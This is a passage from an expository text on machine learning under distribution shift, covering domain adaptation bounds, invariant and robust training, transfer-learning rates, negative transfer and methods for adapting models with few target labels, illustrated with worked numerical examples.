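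Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin. The input x is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of heads of ½ + θx. The true probability is

½ + μx + εθx

where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. Say μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25. Before anyone uses the model, θ is effectively zero, so the coin lands heads 70% of the time when x is +1. A model trained on these data predicts 70%, but using it raises the true figure to 75%. Retraining raises the prediction to 75% and the true figure to about 76%. With further retraining, both settle at 76.7%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining on the data it produces would not change it.

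Another model can have a lower loss than the stable model even though its probabilities are less accurate. If the model predicts 90% when x is +1, the true figure is 80%, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because its influence has made the coin more predictable. A bank that minimised its loss in this way could be pushing its riskiest borrowers further towards default.

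Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution does not respond too strongly to the model. Retraining can fail to converge without these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms reaches stability no matter how the distribution responds. Both results depend on labels observed while the model is in use. The developer can't collect these labels in advance, because the target distribution doesn't exist until somebody deploys the model.

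### What unlabelled data can and cannot bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove an upper limit on a rule's target error that applies to any type of shift. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P,Q) + λ

The first term is the rule's source error, which the developer can estimate from held-out source data.

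The divergence d(P,Q) measures how much the inputs have changed in ways relevant to the allowed rules. It equals twice the largest difference, across all pairs of these rules, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. A developer can approximate it without labels, using the same kind of source-versus-target classifier that gives importance weights.

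The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single allowed rule can achieve. It is small only if one rule works well on both the source and the target.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their disagreement rate is higher on the target than on the source by at most ½ d(P,Q). On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Adding these two limits to the target error of h* gives the result.

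The table applies the bound to the rule y = x in the infection example.

| Case | Source error | ½ d(P,Q) | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 10% | 0 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Preventive treatment | 10% | 0 | 29.8% | 39.8% | 20.2% |
| Reversed risks | 10% | 0 | 100% | 110% | 90% |
| Covariate shift (60% infected) | 10% | 34% | 29.5% | 73.5% | 19.5% |

The source error and the divergence are the same with no shift, with the preventive treatment and with the reversed risks. Without target labels, a developer can estimate only these two terms, so the developer cannot measure the effect of concept shift, which appears only in λ.

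However, λ also depends on things other than concept shift. It is 20% even when nothing has changed, because the best rule is wrong 10% of the time in each place. It is higher under covariate shift because the target contains more of the people whose illness is hard to predict. Another bound in the same paper has a separate term for the average gap between P(y=1|x) and Q(y=1|x). This gap is zero under covariate shift and 10.2 points for the preventive treatment. Adding the 10.2 points to the source error of 10% gives exactly the actual error of 20.2%. Ben-David and colleagues expected the gap to be small in practice, but that is an empirical question.

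### Can a better algorithm avoid these terms?

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that without target labels no algorithm can do well in general unless both the divergence and λ are small. Both conditions are still needed under covariate shift. In one of the paper's examples, the source inputs are odd-numbered points on a line and all have the outcome 0, while the target inputs are the even-numbered points between them and all have the outcome 1. Splitting the line at a threshold hardly separates the two sets of inputs, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets. Yet the best rule for the source is wrong about nearly every target input.

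A new photograph is almost never identical to one in the training set, so assuming that identical photographs have the same label is not much use unless similar photographs usually have the same label too.

The same paper shows that reweighting can succeed completely or fail completely on the same data. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The allowed rules predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9. Now suppose all the target inputs are above 0.9. Reweighting ignores the source data below 0.9 and moves the threshold to 1. If P(y|x) hasn't changed, this cuts the target error from 100% to zero. If concept shift has reversed the outcomes above 0.9, it raises the error from zero to 100%. The developer sees the same source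 data and unlabelled target inputs in both cases.

Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings in which unlabelled target data provably help. One of their results considers only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", one of which is always right in the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that a single labelled target example would be enough to choose between them.

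### Aligned features with opposite labels

The bound inspired many methods that train a neural network to convert inputs into features with the same distribution in the source and the target, and to classify the source examples correctly. This training makes the first two terms of the bound small but can make λ larger.

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example with one input variable. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 1.5. Predicting 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere is therefore correct throughout both domains, so λ is zero.

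Now suppose that the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the source outcome is 1 in the upper half, and the target outcome is 1 in the lower half. For any rule that uses these features, the source and target errors add up to 1, so λ rises from 0 to 1. A rule that makes no errors on the source, for example, is wrong about every target example.

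The network could instead have replaced each target input x with 2 − x. The features would match just as well, and the labels would agree everywhere. Without target labels, nothing in the data shows which conversion is right.

Matching can also discard the best input when the class proportions differ. If the features have the same distribution in the source and the target, any rule that uses them predicts illness equally often in both. When 20% of people are ill in the source and 2% in the target, the rule's error rates in the two must add up to at least 18%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general but looser lower bound on this total, about 3.4% in this case.

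They also trained a popular feature-matching method, DANN, to transfer digit recognition between three datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Their theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that the class proportions alone caused the decline.

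### Predictors that are stable across several sources

Comparing labelled data from several sources may show which relations between features and labels are unreliable. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every source. This helps with a new target only if the relation that was stable across the sources also holds in the target.

In the vaccination example, suppose a developer has data from two regions but no vaccination records. If 80% of people are unvaccinated in one region and 50% in the other, the risk for somebody with an infected housemate is 68% in the first region and 50% in the second. The developer can see from this difference that the relation is unstable. If 80% are unvaccinated in both regions, the relation looks stable, but the model will still fail after the campaign.

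Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, analyse what data a developer needs with one source and one target, assuming that at least one candidate set of features suits both. Source data are sufficient if every set of features that classifies the source well also works in the target. Unlabelled target data can rule out features that place target examples far from any source example. If the remaining candidates still lead to different predictions, the developer needs target labels. For example, shape and colour might each identify every object in the source but give different answers in the target. If all the target's shapes and colours also appear in the source, only target labels can show which feature to trust, though a few should be enough.

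Kellis adds that the kind of stability to look for depends on what causes what. If the setting affects only some of the inputs, it makes sense to look for features with the same distribution everywhere. If it affects all of them, the developer should instead look for features with the same relation to the outcome everywhere. Abdelsamea and colleagues report that it is still unclear when researchers can reliably identify stable causal mechanisms in medical imaging, especially if scanning methods, labelling practices and disease rates all change at once.

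### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case error over a set U of possible target distributions:

minimise over h: max ε_Q(h), over all Q in U

This gives a guarantee if the true target is in U. Choosing U is difficult because a small set may leave out the target and a large one may leave no useful rule. Suppose the developer knows only that the unvaccinated share will be between 50% and 90%. The risk for someone with an infected housemate is then between 50% and 74%, so predicting "ill" is right at least half the time. If the share could be anywhere between 10% and 90%, the risk is between 26% and 74%. The safest probability to predict is then 50%, which gives no guidance. If U includes both Town 1 and Town 2 from the start of this section, the best possible guarantee is an error of 50%.

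Group DRO avoids choosing U from scratch by minimising the error in the worst source group. This protects against changes in how common each group is, but not against a relation between inputs and outcome that none of the groups contains.

### What large comparisons found

The usual baseline for these methods is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means ordinary training on all the source data pooled together. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing between models. They found that carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art on all the datasets.

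*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports average accuracies across five DomainBed datasets of 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. IRM did slightly better than ERM on two of them, but on DomainNet both IRM and group DRO were about 7 points worse than ERM. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests an explanation: adding a penalty for instability may make the model fit the source data less well, which hurts its accuracy everywhere.

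We can learn little about concept shift from these averages, because the datasets mostly contain pictures from different places or in different styles, and a drawing of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. Coloured MNIST is a better test, because the colour of its digits is associated with the label and this association is reversed in one of its three domains. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that when this was the test domain, ERM was 21.1% accurate, IRM 21.5% and group DRO 21.2%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, so a method can do much better when the sources differ in a helpful way. But this method succeeded only because the digits' shapes still had the same relationship to the label. If that relationship had been reversed too, relying on shape would have made the predictions worse.

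More recent work has not overturned the general finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes ERM as hard to beat and cites a theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally outperform it in the worst case. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) uses ERM's strong performance to motivate a new benchmark that combines several types of data. Kellis reports a similar result for WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, but notes that the methods tested there did not use knowledge of what caused each shift. In the aspirin example, such knowledge replaced target labels.

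## What a few target labels add to many source labels: the theory

A developer who lacks such causal knowledge needs target labels, and how many depends on how useful the source labels are. Learning theorists express this as the number of target labels that would be as useful as a given number of source labels. Every such comparison depends on an assumption about how the source and the target are related.

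### A weaker signal with the same best answer

Cai and Wei study posterior drift in which P(y|x) changes but the most likely outcome for each x stays the same. Cameras A and B fit this description, but Camera C does not, because its clue has reversed. One of Cai and Wei's examples is crowdsourcing, where volunteers label many images cheaply and experts label a few accurately. The volunteers make more mistakes than the experts, but they are still right more often than not.

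Write p(x) for P(y=1|x) and q(x) for Q(y=1|x). The distance of each probability from ½ is the signal at x, since it shows how strongly the labels there favour one class. The assumption is

[p(x) − ½] · [q(x) − ½] ≥ 0 and |p(x) − ½| ≥ C · |q(x) − ½|^γ

The left-hand inequality requires p and q to be on the same side of ½. The right-hand inequality sets a minimum for the source signal, where C is a positive constant and γ is the "relative signal exponent". If C is 1 and γ is 2, the source probability must be at least 66% where the target probability is 90%, and at least 51% where it is 60%.

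The number of labels needed to detect a majority grows with the inverse square of the signal. Detecting it takes about six times as many source labels as target labels at the 90% input, and about a hundred times as many at the 60% input. Weak source labels are therefore least useful for inputs where the majority is close to 50%.

Cai and Wei also need to know how quickly q changes from one input to the next and how common close calls are:

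|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ constant · (distance from x to x′)^α

Q(|q(x) − ½| < t) ≤ constant · t^β

Here α and β mean the same as in Maity and colleagues' rate for label shift (Cai and Wei use the two letters the other way round). With d input features, n_P source labels and n_Q target labels, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee in the worst case is, apart from constants,

( n_P^((2α+d)/(2γα+d)) + n_Q )^(−α(1+β)/(2α+d))

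With no source data, only n_Q remains inside the brackets, so the term with n_P is the number of target labels that the source labels are equivalent to.

A rough calculation shows where this term comes from. Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, and α = 1, so that q changes by about 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. A method can classify an input by a vote among the labelled examples in a square around it with sides of 0.1. With 10,000 target labels, each square contains about 100, which is barely enough to detect a signal of 0.1. If γ is 2, the source signal in that square may be only 0.01. Detecting it takes about 10,000 source labels in the square, or a million in total, so a million source labels are about as useful as 10,000 target labels.

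With α = 1 and d = 2, the exponent on n_P simplifies to 2/(1+γ). The table also uses β = 1 and, like all the exchange rates in this section, omits constants.

| γ | Value of a million source labels, in target labels | Fall in guaranteed regret from adding 1,000 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 million | Almost none |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.05% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 4 | About 250 | 55% |

When γ is below 1, a source label is worth more than a target label. This can happen if experts labelled the source and volunteers labelled the target. When γ is 1 or 2, a few target labels add little to a million source labels. Even with no target labels, the regret shrinks towards zero as the source grows. This is consistent with the impossibility results for concept shift, which depend on reversals that Cai and Wei's assumption rules out.

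With more features, source labels become more useful relative to target labels. At γ = 2 and 20 features, a million source labels are as useful as about 316,000 target labels, because the main difficulty is then finding similar examples, which is equally hard with both kinds of label. But learning also becomes much slower. Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many labels with two features and about 2,000 times as many with 20.

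The method that achieves the best rate takes a weighted vote among the nearest labelled examples. With a million source labels, 10,000 target labels, two features and γ = 2, Cai and Wei's formulas give about 7,000 source neighbours and 70 target neighbours. Each target neighbour has about twelve times the weight of a source neighbour.

### A source that covers the target thinly

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study covariate shift instead. Source labels are then just as accurate as target labels, but there may be few of them where the target needs them. Let B(x,r) be the set of inputs within a distance r of x, and let D be the greatest distance between any two inputs. Kpotufe and Martinet assume that for target inputs x and every r up to D,

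P(B(x,r)) ≥ C · (r/D)^κ · Q(B(x,r))

They call the exponent γ, but we write κ to avoid confusion with Cai and Wei's γ. If κ is 0, the source's share of examples in each part of the target is at least some fixed fraction of the target's share, as in the marker example, where no importance weight was above 2.31. If κ is 2, the ratio of source to target examples within a given distance of x can fall to a quarter each time we halve that distance.

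If the target is spread fairly evenly over its support, n_P source labels are equivalent to n_P^((2α+d)/(2α+d+κ)) target labels. With α = 1 and d = 2, a million source labels are equivalent to about 63,000 target labels at κ = 1, 10,000 at κ = 2 and 1,000 at κ = 4. If some target inputs lie outside the source's support, κ is infinite and the source labels hardly improve the guarantee.

This exponent can be small even when other measures suggest that transfer is hopeless. In one of Kpotufe and Martinet's examples, the source inputs fill a cube and the target inputs lie on a plane through it. The importance weights don't exist, because the source has zero probability of producing a point exactly on the plane. A divergence of the kind used in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is at least ½, which makes such a bound useless. But κ is only 1, because many source examples lie close to the plane.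 In the other direction, from the plane to the cube, κ is infinite. Transfer can thus be easy in one direction and very hard in the other, which a symmetric measure of distance can't show.

Kpotufe and Martinet's lower bound applies even to a method that is given both input distributions exactly, so unlimited unlabelled data would not improve the rate.

### Choosing a labelling budget

Both of these results concern methods that can learn a boundary of almost any shape. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, instead consider a fixed family of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Write r_P(h) and r_Q(h) for the regret of a rule h on the source and on the target. The transfer exponent ρ is the smallest number for which every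 rule in the family satisfies

r_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · r_P(h)

If C is 1 and ρ is 2, a rule with a source regret of 1% could have a target regret as high as 10%, and the source regret would have to fall to 0.01% to guarantee a target regret of at most 1%. When the source and target labels are equally noisy, n_P source labels are worth about n_P^(1/ρ) target labels, ignoring the VC dimension. A million source labels are therefore worth about 1,000 target labels at ρ = 2 and about 32 at ρ = 4.

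The best regret that can be guaranteed using the source and target datasets together is the lower of the regrets guaranteed by each alone, up to constants and logarithmic factors. A developer who knew which dataset was more informative could therefore discard the other without getting a worse rate.

If a developer trains a model on each dataset and uses 100 held-out target labels to choose between the two models, the comparison can easily be wrong by several percentage points. A nearly perfect source model may then lose to a worse target model. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method first finds all the rules whose target error is close enough to the lowest that the difference could be chance, then picks the one with the lowest source error. This achieves the best rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring the developer to know ρ.

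They also consider a developer who can buy both kinds of label at different prices and wants to bring the target regret down to ε. Here κ compares how often a rule disagrees with the best rule on source inputs and on target inputs. If the noise is low and the VC dimension is v, it takes roughly v/ε target labels or v/ε^κ source labels. Suppose v = 10 and κ = 2:

| Permitted regret | Target labels needed | Source labels needed | Source labels are the better buy if a target label costs more than |
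|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 4,000 | 20 times as much |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 times as much |

When κ is above 1, source labels therefore become a worse bargain as the developer demands more accuracy.

The developer can get close to the lower cost without knowing κ. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure, the developer spends about the same amount on each kind of label and doubles the spending every round. After each round, the developer checks whether the target labels alone now guarantee a regret below ε, and whether all the rules that fit the source about equally well also give nearly the same answers on a large pool of unlabelled target inputs. The developer stops as soon as either check succeeds. The total cost is at most the cheaper option's cost times a constant and a logarithmic factor.

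The check on unlabelled inputs is valid only if the best rule for the source is also the best for the target. On Camera C's photographs, the rules learned from Camera A would all predict the same wrong labels.

Kpotufe and Martinet's similar method for covariate shift requests a label for a target input only if too few of its neighbours already have one. With a million source labels, two features and κ = 2, it requests no labels if the budget is below about 1,000. But according to their rate, target labels start to make a substantial difference only at around 10,000. With a budget between these figures, the method may request labels that make little difference.

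### When the two datasets complement each other

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, show that in some problems, using the source and target datasets together can give a much lower regret than using either alone. They call this strong transfer. In weak transfer, the better dataset decides the outcome, so there is little reason to combine them.

One of their examples has two features, x₁ and x₂. In the target, the features are independent, and the outcome is x₁ plus random noise with variance 1. In the source, x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Each allowed rule predicts the outcome by multiplying one feature by a number c and ignoring the other. The loss is the squared error.

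With a million source examples, the developer can estimate c precisely enough for a regret of about 0.000001, but cannot tell which feature to use in the target. Choosing x₂ would give a regret of 2 there. Twenty target examples alone would leave a regret of about 0.05, because they are too few to estimate c precisely, but they are enough to reject x₂ in more than 99% of samples. The developer can then use x₁ with the source estimate of c, which gives a regret of about 0.000001.

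The difference between the two regimes comes down to which rules are still possible. Let ε_P and ε_Q be the regrets achievable on each distribution using only its own data. Under weak transfer, the best guarantee is

min( ε_Q, δ(ε_P) )

where δ(ε_P) is the highest target regret of any rule whose source regret is at most ε_P. In the example this is the lower of 0.05 and about 2. Under strong transfer, the guarantee is (in simplified form) the highest target regret of any rule that passes both tests at once, with a target regret of at most ε_Q and a source regret of at most ε_P. Only rules that use x₁ with c very close to 1 pass both.

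The transfer exponent ρ from 2020 does not capture this benefit. A rule can be perfect on the source and bad on the target, so ρ is infinite, and even a million source labels would appear useless.

*Help Me Help You* also proves that strong transfer never occurs when both the loss and the family of rules are convex. A family is convex if any weighted average of two allowed rules is also allowed, as in ordinary linear regression. If the example allowed rules that used both features, the source data would show only that the two coefficients add up to 1, and twenty target examples would have to determine how to split that total between x₁ and x₂. Using the source data would cut the regret from about 0.1 to 0.05, but a larger source sample would not reduce it further.

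### Negative transfer

When the best answers differ between source and target, using the source can do harm. Negative transfer occurs when a model trained on both datasets has a higher expected target regret than the model that the developer would have trained on the target labels alone:

E[ r_Q(model from both datasets) ] > E[ r_Q(model from target data only) ]

The expectation is over the random draw of the training examples. Whether the inequality holds depends on the distributions, the method and the sample sizes, so a source that helps with 20 target labels may do harm with 20,000.

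In the simplest example from *Help Me Help You*, there is only one input, and its label is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. If source labels outnumber target labels, a model trained on the pooled data is always wrong on the target. Training on a single target label alone would give the right answer. Pooling can do harm even when the best rule is the same in both places, if the source is much larger and its labels are noisier.

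Fan and colleagues study how much a source can still contribute when its best classifier may differ from the target's at any input. They count the source signal at x as |p(x) − ½| if p and q are on the same side of ½, and as zero otherwise. The "ambiguity level" A(z) is an upper limit on the average of |q(x) − ½| over the target, counting only inputs where

- the target probability is within z of ½, and
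- the source signal is no more than C · |q(x) − ½|^γ.

It measures how much regret could come from inputs near the decision boundary where the source is weak or misleading. It excludes other inputs because a moderate number of target labels is enough to classify them.

Their method, Transfer Around Boundary (TAB), estimates q(x) from the target labels. If the estimate is at least τ away from ½, the method follows it. Otherwise it uses the classifier trained on the source. With suitable smoothness conditions and a suitable τ, its regret is at most, apart from constants and logarithms, the smaller of

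n_P^(−α(1+β)/(2γα+d)) + A(2τ) and n_Q^(−α(1+β)/(2α+d))

The second expression is the rate for target data alone. Fan and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

An unreliable source can replace only a limited number of target labels, however many source labels there are. Suppose that p and q never differ by more than Δ, and that α = β = 1 and d = 2. Even unlimited source labels then leave a worst-case regret of about Δ², which about 1/Δ⁴ target labels can achieve on their own. The source can therefore replace at most about 160,000 target labels if the probabilities differ by up to 5 percentage points, 10,000 if they differ by up to 10 points, and 625 if they differ by up to 20.

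The guarantee against negative transfer concerns rates, so TAB can still do worse than target data alone in a particular case. Suppose a developer has the old infection model, which predicts illness for infected people, and collects labels for 100 people in a new town, 26 of them infected. Fan and colleagues' rule of thumb is to set τ between 0.5/√n_Q and 1/√n_Q, which here is between 0.05 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1, TAB uses the source whenever the estimated risk for infected people is between 40% and 60%.

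| True risk for infected people in the town | Wrong prediction for them, target data only | Wrong prediction for them, TAB | Average regret, target data only | Average regret, TAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% of samples | 7% of samples | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 30% (preventive treatment) | 3% of samples | 13% of samples | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

The second row shows negative transfer, though much less than results from using the old rule without any target labels, which has a regret of 10.4 points.

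### The exponents are unknown

A developer can't look up γ, κ or ρ for a real problem, and γ is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the source and target probabilities near the decision boundary. Where the target probability is 60%, γ = 1 implies a source probability of at least 60%, while γ = 2 allows one as low as 51% (with C = 1). With a large source sample, the developer could easily tell 60% from 51%. But they would first need to find the inputs where the target probability is 60%, which takes about as many target labels as learning to classify them.

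Adaptive procedures avoid the problem by never estimating the exponent. Cai and Wei's version starts from the labelled example nearest to x and adds one neighbour at a time from the combined data. If the source and target neighbours favour the same class, it calculates

k_P · (p̂ − ½)² + k_Q · (q̂ − ½)²

where k_P and k_Q are the numbers of neighbours from each dataset, and p̂ and q̂ are the shares of them with label 1. If they favour different classes, it uses the larger of the two terms. It stops and makes a prediction once the result exceeds (d + 3) · log(n_P + n_Q).

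When the exponents are unknown, the guarantee divides each sample size by log(n_P + n_Q). A million source labels then count as about 72,000, which at γ = 2 is equivalent to about 1,700 target labels instead of 10,000. The stopping rule is also conservative. With two features and a million labels, the search continues until there are 277 neighbours, even if the vote is unanimous.

Cai and Wei tested the procedure on satellite data, using 50 expert labels and between 25 and 800 volunteer labels to distinguish farmland from forest. The procedure was more accurate than a standard adaptive method that pooled the two sets of labels, especially with 100 to 400 volunteer labels. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small task with 166 test examples.

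Adapting to γ removes the need to know it, but the source and target must still agree on which class is likelier. *Help Me Help You* drops that requirement too. Its procedure finds the set of rules that fit the target labels about as well as possible and the corresponding set for the source. It returns a rule in both sets or, if there is none, the rule with the lowest source error from a narrower set of rules that fit the target well. The resulting rate is never worse than with target data alone, and it includes the benefits of strong transfer. The procedure is computationally efficient for linear regression with squared loss, but Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their adaptive methods as mostly theoretical and leave more general models to future work.

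Even with a perfect adaptive method, a developer would not know in advance whether 500 target labels will be enough. The rates leave out constants, which could change any of the exchange rates given here between source and target labels by a large factor. They also describe the worst case among all pairs of distributions with a given exponent, so a particular source may be far more useful than its exponent suggests. Collecting labels in rounds, as in the 2020 procedure, still lets the developer stop early when the source turns out to be good.

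## Methods for adapting a model with few target labels

Developers with a few target labels mostly use one of four approaches. They train on the source and target labels together, learn a correction to the source model, continue training a source network on the target labels, or include labeled target examples in a pretrained model's context. Each approach works only if the source and target have something in common, and can cause negative transfer if they don't.

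### Pooling with weights

The simplest approach combines the two datasets and counts each target example w times. In the infection example, the source data include 260 infected people, 180 of whom fell ill. Suppose that in a town that uses the preventive treatment, the developer finds 20 infected people, and 6 of them are ill. The estimated risk for infected people is then

(180 + 6w) / (260 + 20w)

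With a weight of w = 1, the estimate is 66%, so the model still predicts illness. The estimate falls below 50% only if w is above 12.5. But if the town had not adopted the treatment, such a large weight would only have made the estimate noisier.

A version of the bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 describes the trade-off between sampling noise and error from the shift. Let β be the target's share of the examples and α its share of the total weight. The noise term is proportional to √(α²/β + (1−α)²/(1−β)), and the shift term is proportional to 1 − α. If 1% of the examples come from the target, raising their share of the weight from 1% to 50% roughly halves the shift term but multiplies the noise term by five.

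A single weight also applies to every input. The preventive treatment changes the risk only for infected people, so a weight low enough for them underuses the good source data about everyone else.

Du, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning via Transformation Functions*, tested pooling on brain scans of 28 people. The task was to predict one person's response times using 80 of that person's trials and 300 trials from the others. They measured success by R², the share of variation a model explains, which is negative when the model does worse than predicting the average. With kernel ridge regression, a standard method for fitting smooth functions, training on the target trials alone gave an average R² of 0.10, and pooling lowered it to −0.59. A few very bad results pulled that average down, but pooling also lowered the median, from 0.12 to −0.07. The pooled trials all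 had equal weight, so a well-chosen weighting might have done better.

### Learning a correction to the source model

Offset transfer keeps the source model and uses the target labels only to learn how far off it is. Lin and Reimherr (2025), in *Fixed-Gaussian Spectral Algorithms*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Fit a model f_P to the source data.
2. For each target example, calculate the residual z = y − f_P(x).
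3. Fit a second model δ to the residuals.
4. Predict f_P(x) + δ(x) for new target inputs.

This is a form of hypothesis transfer, in which a developer reuses a fitted source model (the "hypothesis"). It works if the difference between the source and target relations is simpler than the target relation itself.

Suppose that a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay from a severity score x between 1 and 10. With plenty of source data, it has learned the correct curve, f_P(x) = 2 + 0.1x². At a second hospital, patients stay two days longer on average at every score. The developer doesn't know this, but has records of ten patients there:

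| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source prediction | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Actual stay | 5.2 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Residual | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The average residual is 2.3, so the corrected model is 4.3 + 0.1x². It overestimates the true average stay by 0.3 days at every score, which is a squared error of 0.09. A straight line fitted to the ten stays alone, 1.87 + 1.14x, is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and its average squared error is 0.63. If the developer knew to include a squared term, a curve fitted to the ten stays would have an average squared error of 0.18.

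Other samples of ten patients would give different figures, so the next table averages over many samples. Each sample has one patient at each severity score, and individual stays vary around the true average with a standard deviation of one day. In the last column, the second hospital discharges mild cases slightly earlier than the first and keeps severe cases much longer. Its stays are still two days longer on average, but the difference rises by half a day per point of severity.

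| Model | Squared error, constant difference | Squared error, rising difference |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, uncorrected | 4.00 | 6.06 |
| Source model plus a constant | 0.10 | 2.16 |
| Source model plus a straight line | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Straight line, target data only | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Curve with a squared term, target data only | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The constant correction does best when the difference between source and target is constant, because it requires estimating only one number. When the difference depends on severity, the constant correction does worse than ignoring the source altogether. A straight-line correction is a little noisier but works in both cases.

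How simple a difference is depends on how the developer expresses it. Du and colleagues let the developer choose the formula that combines the source model with the correction. In scale transfer, for example, the target function is f_P(x) · w(x), where w is the correction. If patients at the second hospital stayed 20% longer at every score, w would be a constant 1.2, while the additive offset would be a curve.

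A natural way to adapt probabilities is to correct their log odds. For label shift with two classes, a constant correction is enough because all the odds change by the same factor. The correction for the preventive treatment must depend on x.

In the brain-scan experiment, offset transfer with kernel ridge regression had an average R² of 0.11, barely above the 0.10 from target data alone. Its main benefit was that its results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.24.

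Lin and Reimherr work out how the error depends on the two sample sizes when the inputs have the same distribution in both places. Apart from constants and logarithms, the expected squared error is

n_P^(−2m_P/(2m_P+d)) + ξ · n_Q^(−2m_δ/(2m_δ+d))

where m_P and m_δ measure how smooth the source function and the correction are, d is the number of inputs, and ξ is roughly the size of the correction relative to the source function. With one input, m_P = 1, m_δ = 3, ξ = 1 and 100 target labels, the second term is 0.019. Learning the whole target function from those labels would give 0.046. With 10,000 source labels, the first term adds only 0.002, so collecting more of them would hardly help. Lin and Reimherr saw this in simulations with 200 target labels. As the source sample grew from 200 to 1,500, the error kept falling when ξ was 0.25 but was almost flat when ξ was 4.

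### Corrections with many features

With hundreds of features, even a linear correction has too many coefficients to estimate from a small target sample. The lasso, a form of linear regression, deals with this by penalising the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets most of them to zero. Trans-Lasso, from Li, Cai and Li (2020), in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, applies the same penalty to the correction:

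- Step 1: on the pooled source and target data, choose w to minimise squared error + λ₁ · Σ|w_j|.
- Step 2: on the target data, choose δ to minimise the squared error of the coefficients w + δ, plus λ₂ · Σ|δ_j|.

The final coefficients are w + δ. The method needs most coefficients to be nearly the same in the source and the target. Suppose that s of the p features matter and that at most h coefficients differ. For a variant designed for this case, Li and colleagues prove that the squared error in the coefficients is, apart from constants,

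s · log p / (n_P + n_Q) + min(h, s) · log p / n_Q

With 500 features, 16 of which matter, 2,000 source examples and 150 target examples, the formula gives 0.13 if two coefficients differ between source and target. The lasso on target data alone would give 0.66. If 16 or more coefficients differ, the formula gives at least 0.71, so using the source data has no benefit.

When there are several source datasets, some may be too different from the target to help. Trans-Lasso ranks them by how much their feature–outcome correlations differ from the target's, then fits one model on the target data alone, one that adds the closest source, one that adds the closest two, and so on. It averages these models using weights chosen on held-out target data. Because the target-only model is always included, bad sources can do only limited harm.

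Li and colleagues used Trans-Lasso to predict the activity of the gene JAM2 in brain tissues from the activity of 1,079 other genes. Each target tissue had 177 samples on average, and the other tissues together had about 15,000. The prediction error was on average 17% lower than with the lasso fitted to the target tissue alone. Using all the other tissues without selecting among them was sometimes worse than using none of them, as in the frontal cortex. In the pituitary, even Trans-Lasso helped only slightly.

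### Fine-tuning a network

Fine-tuning starts from the source network's parameters and continues training on the target labels, usually in small steps. It assumes that a good target model lies close to the source model. The developer has to decide how much of the network to update.

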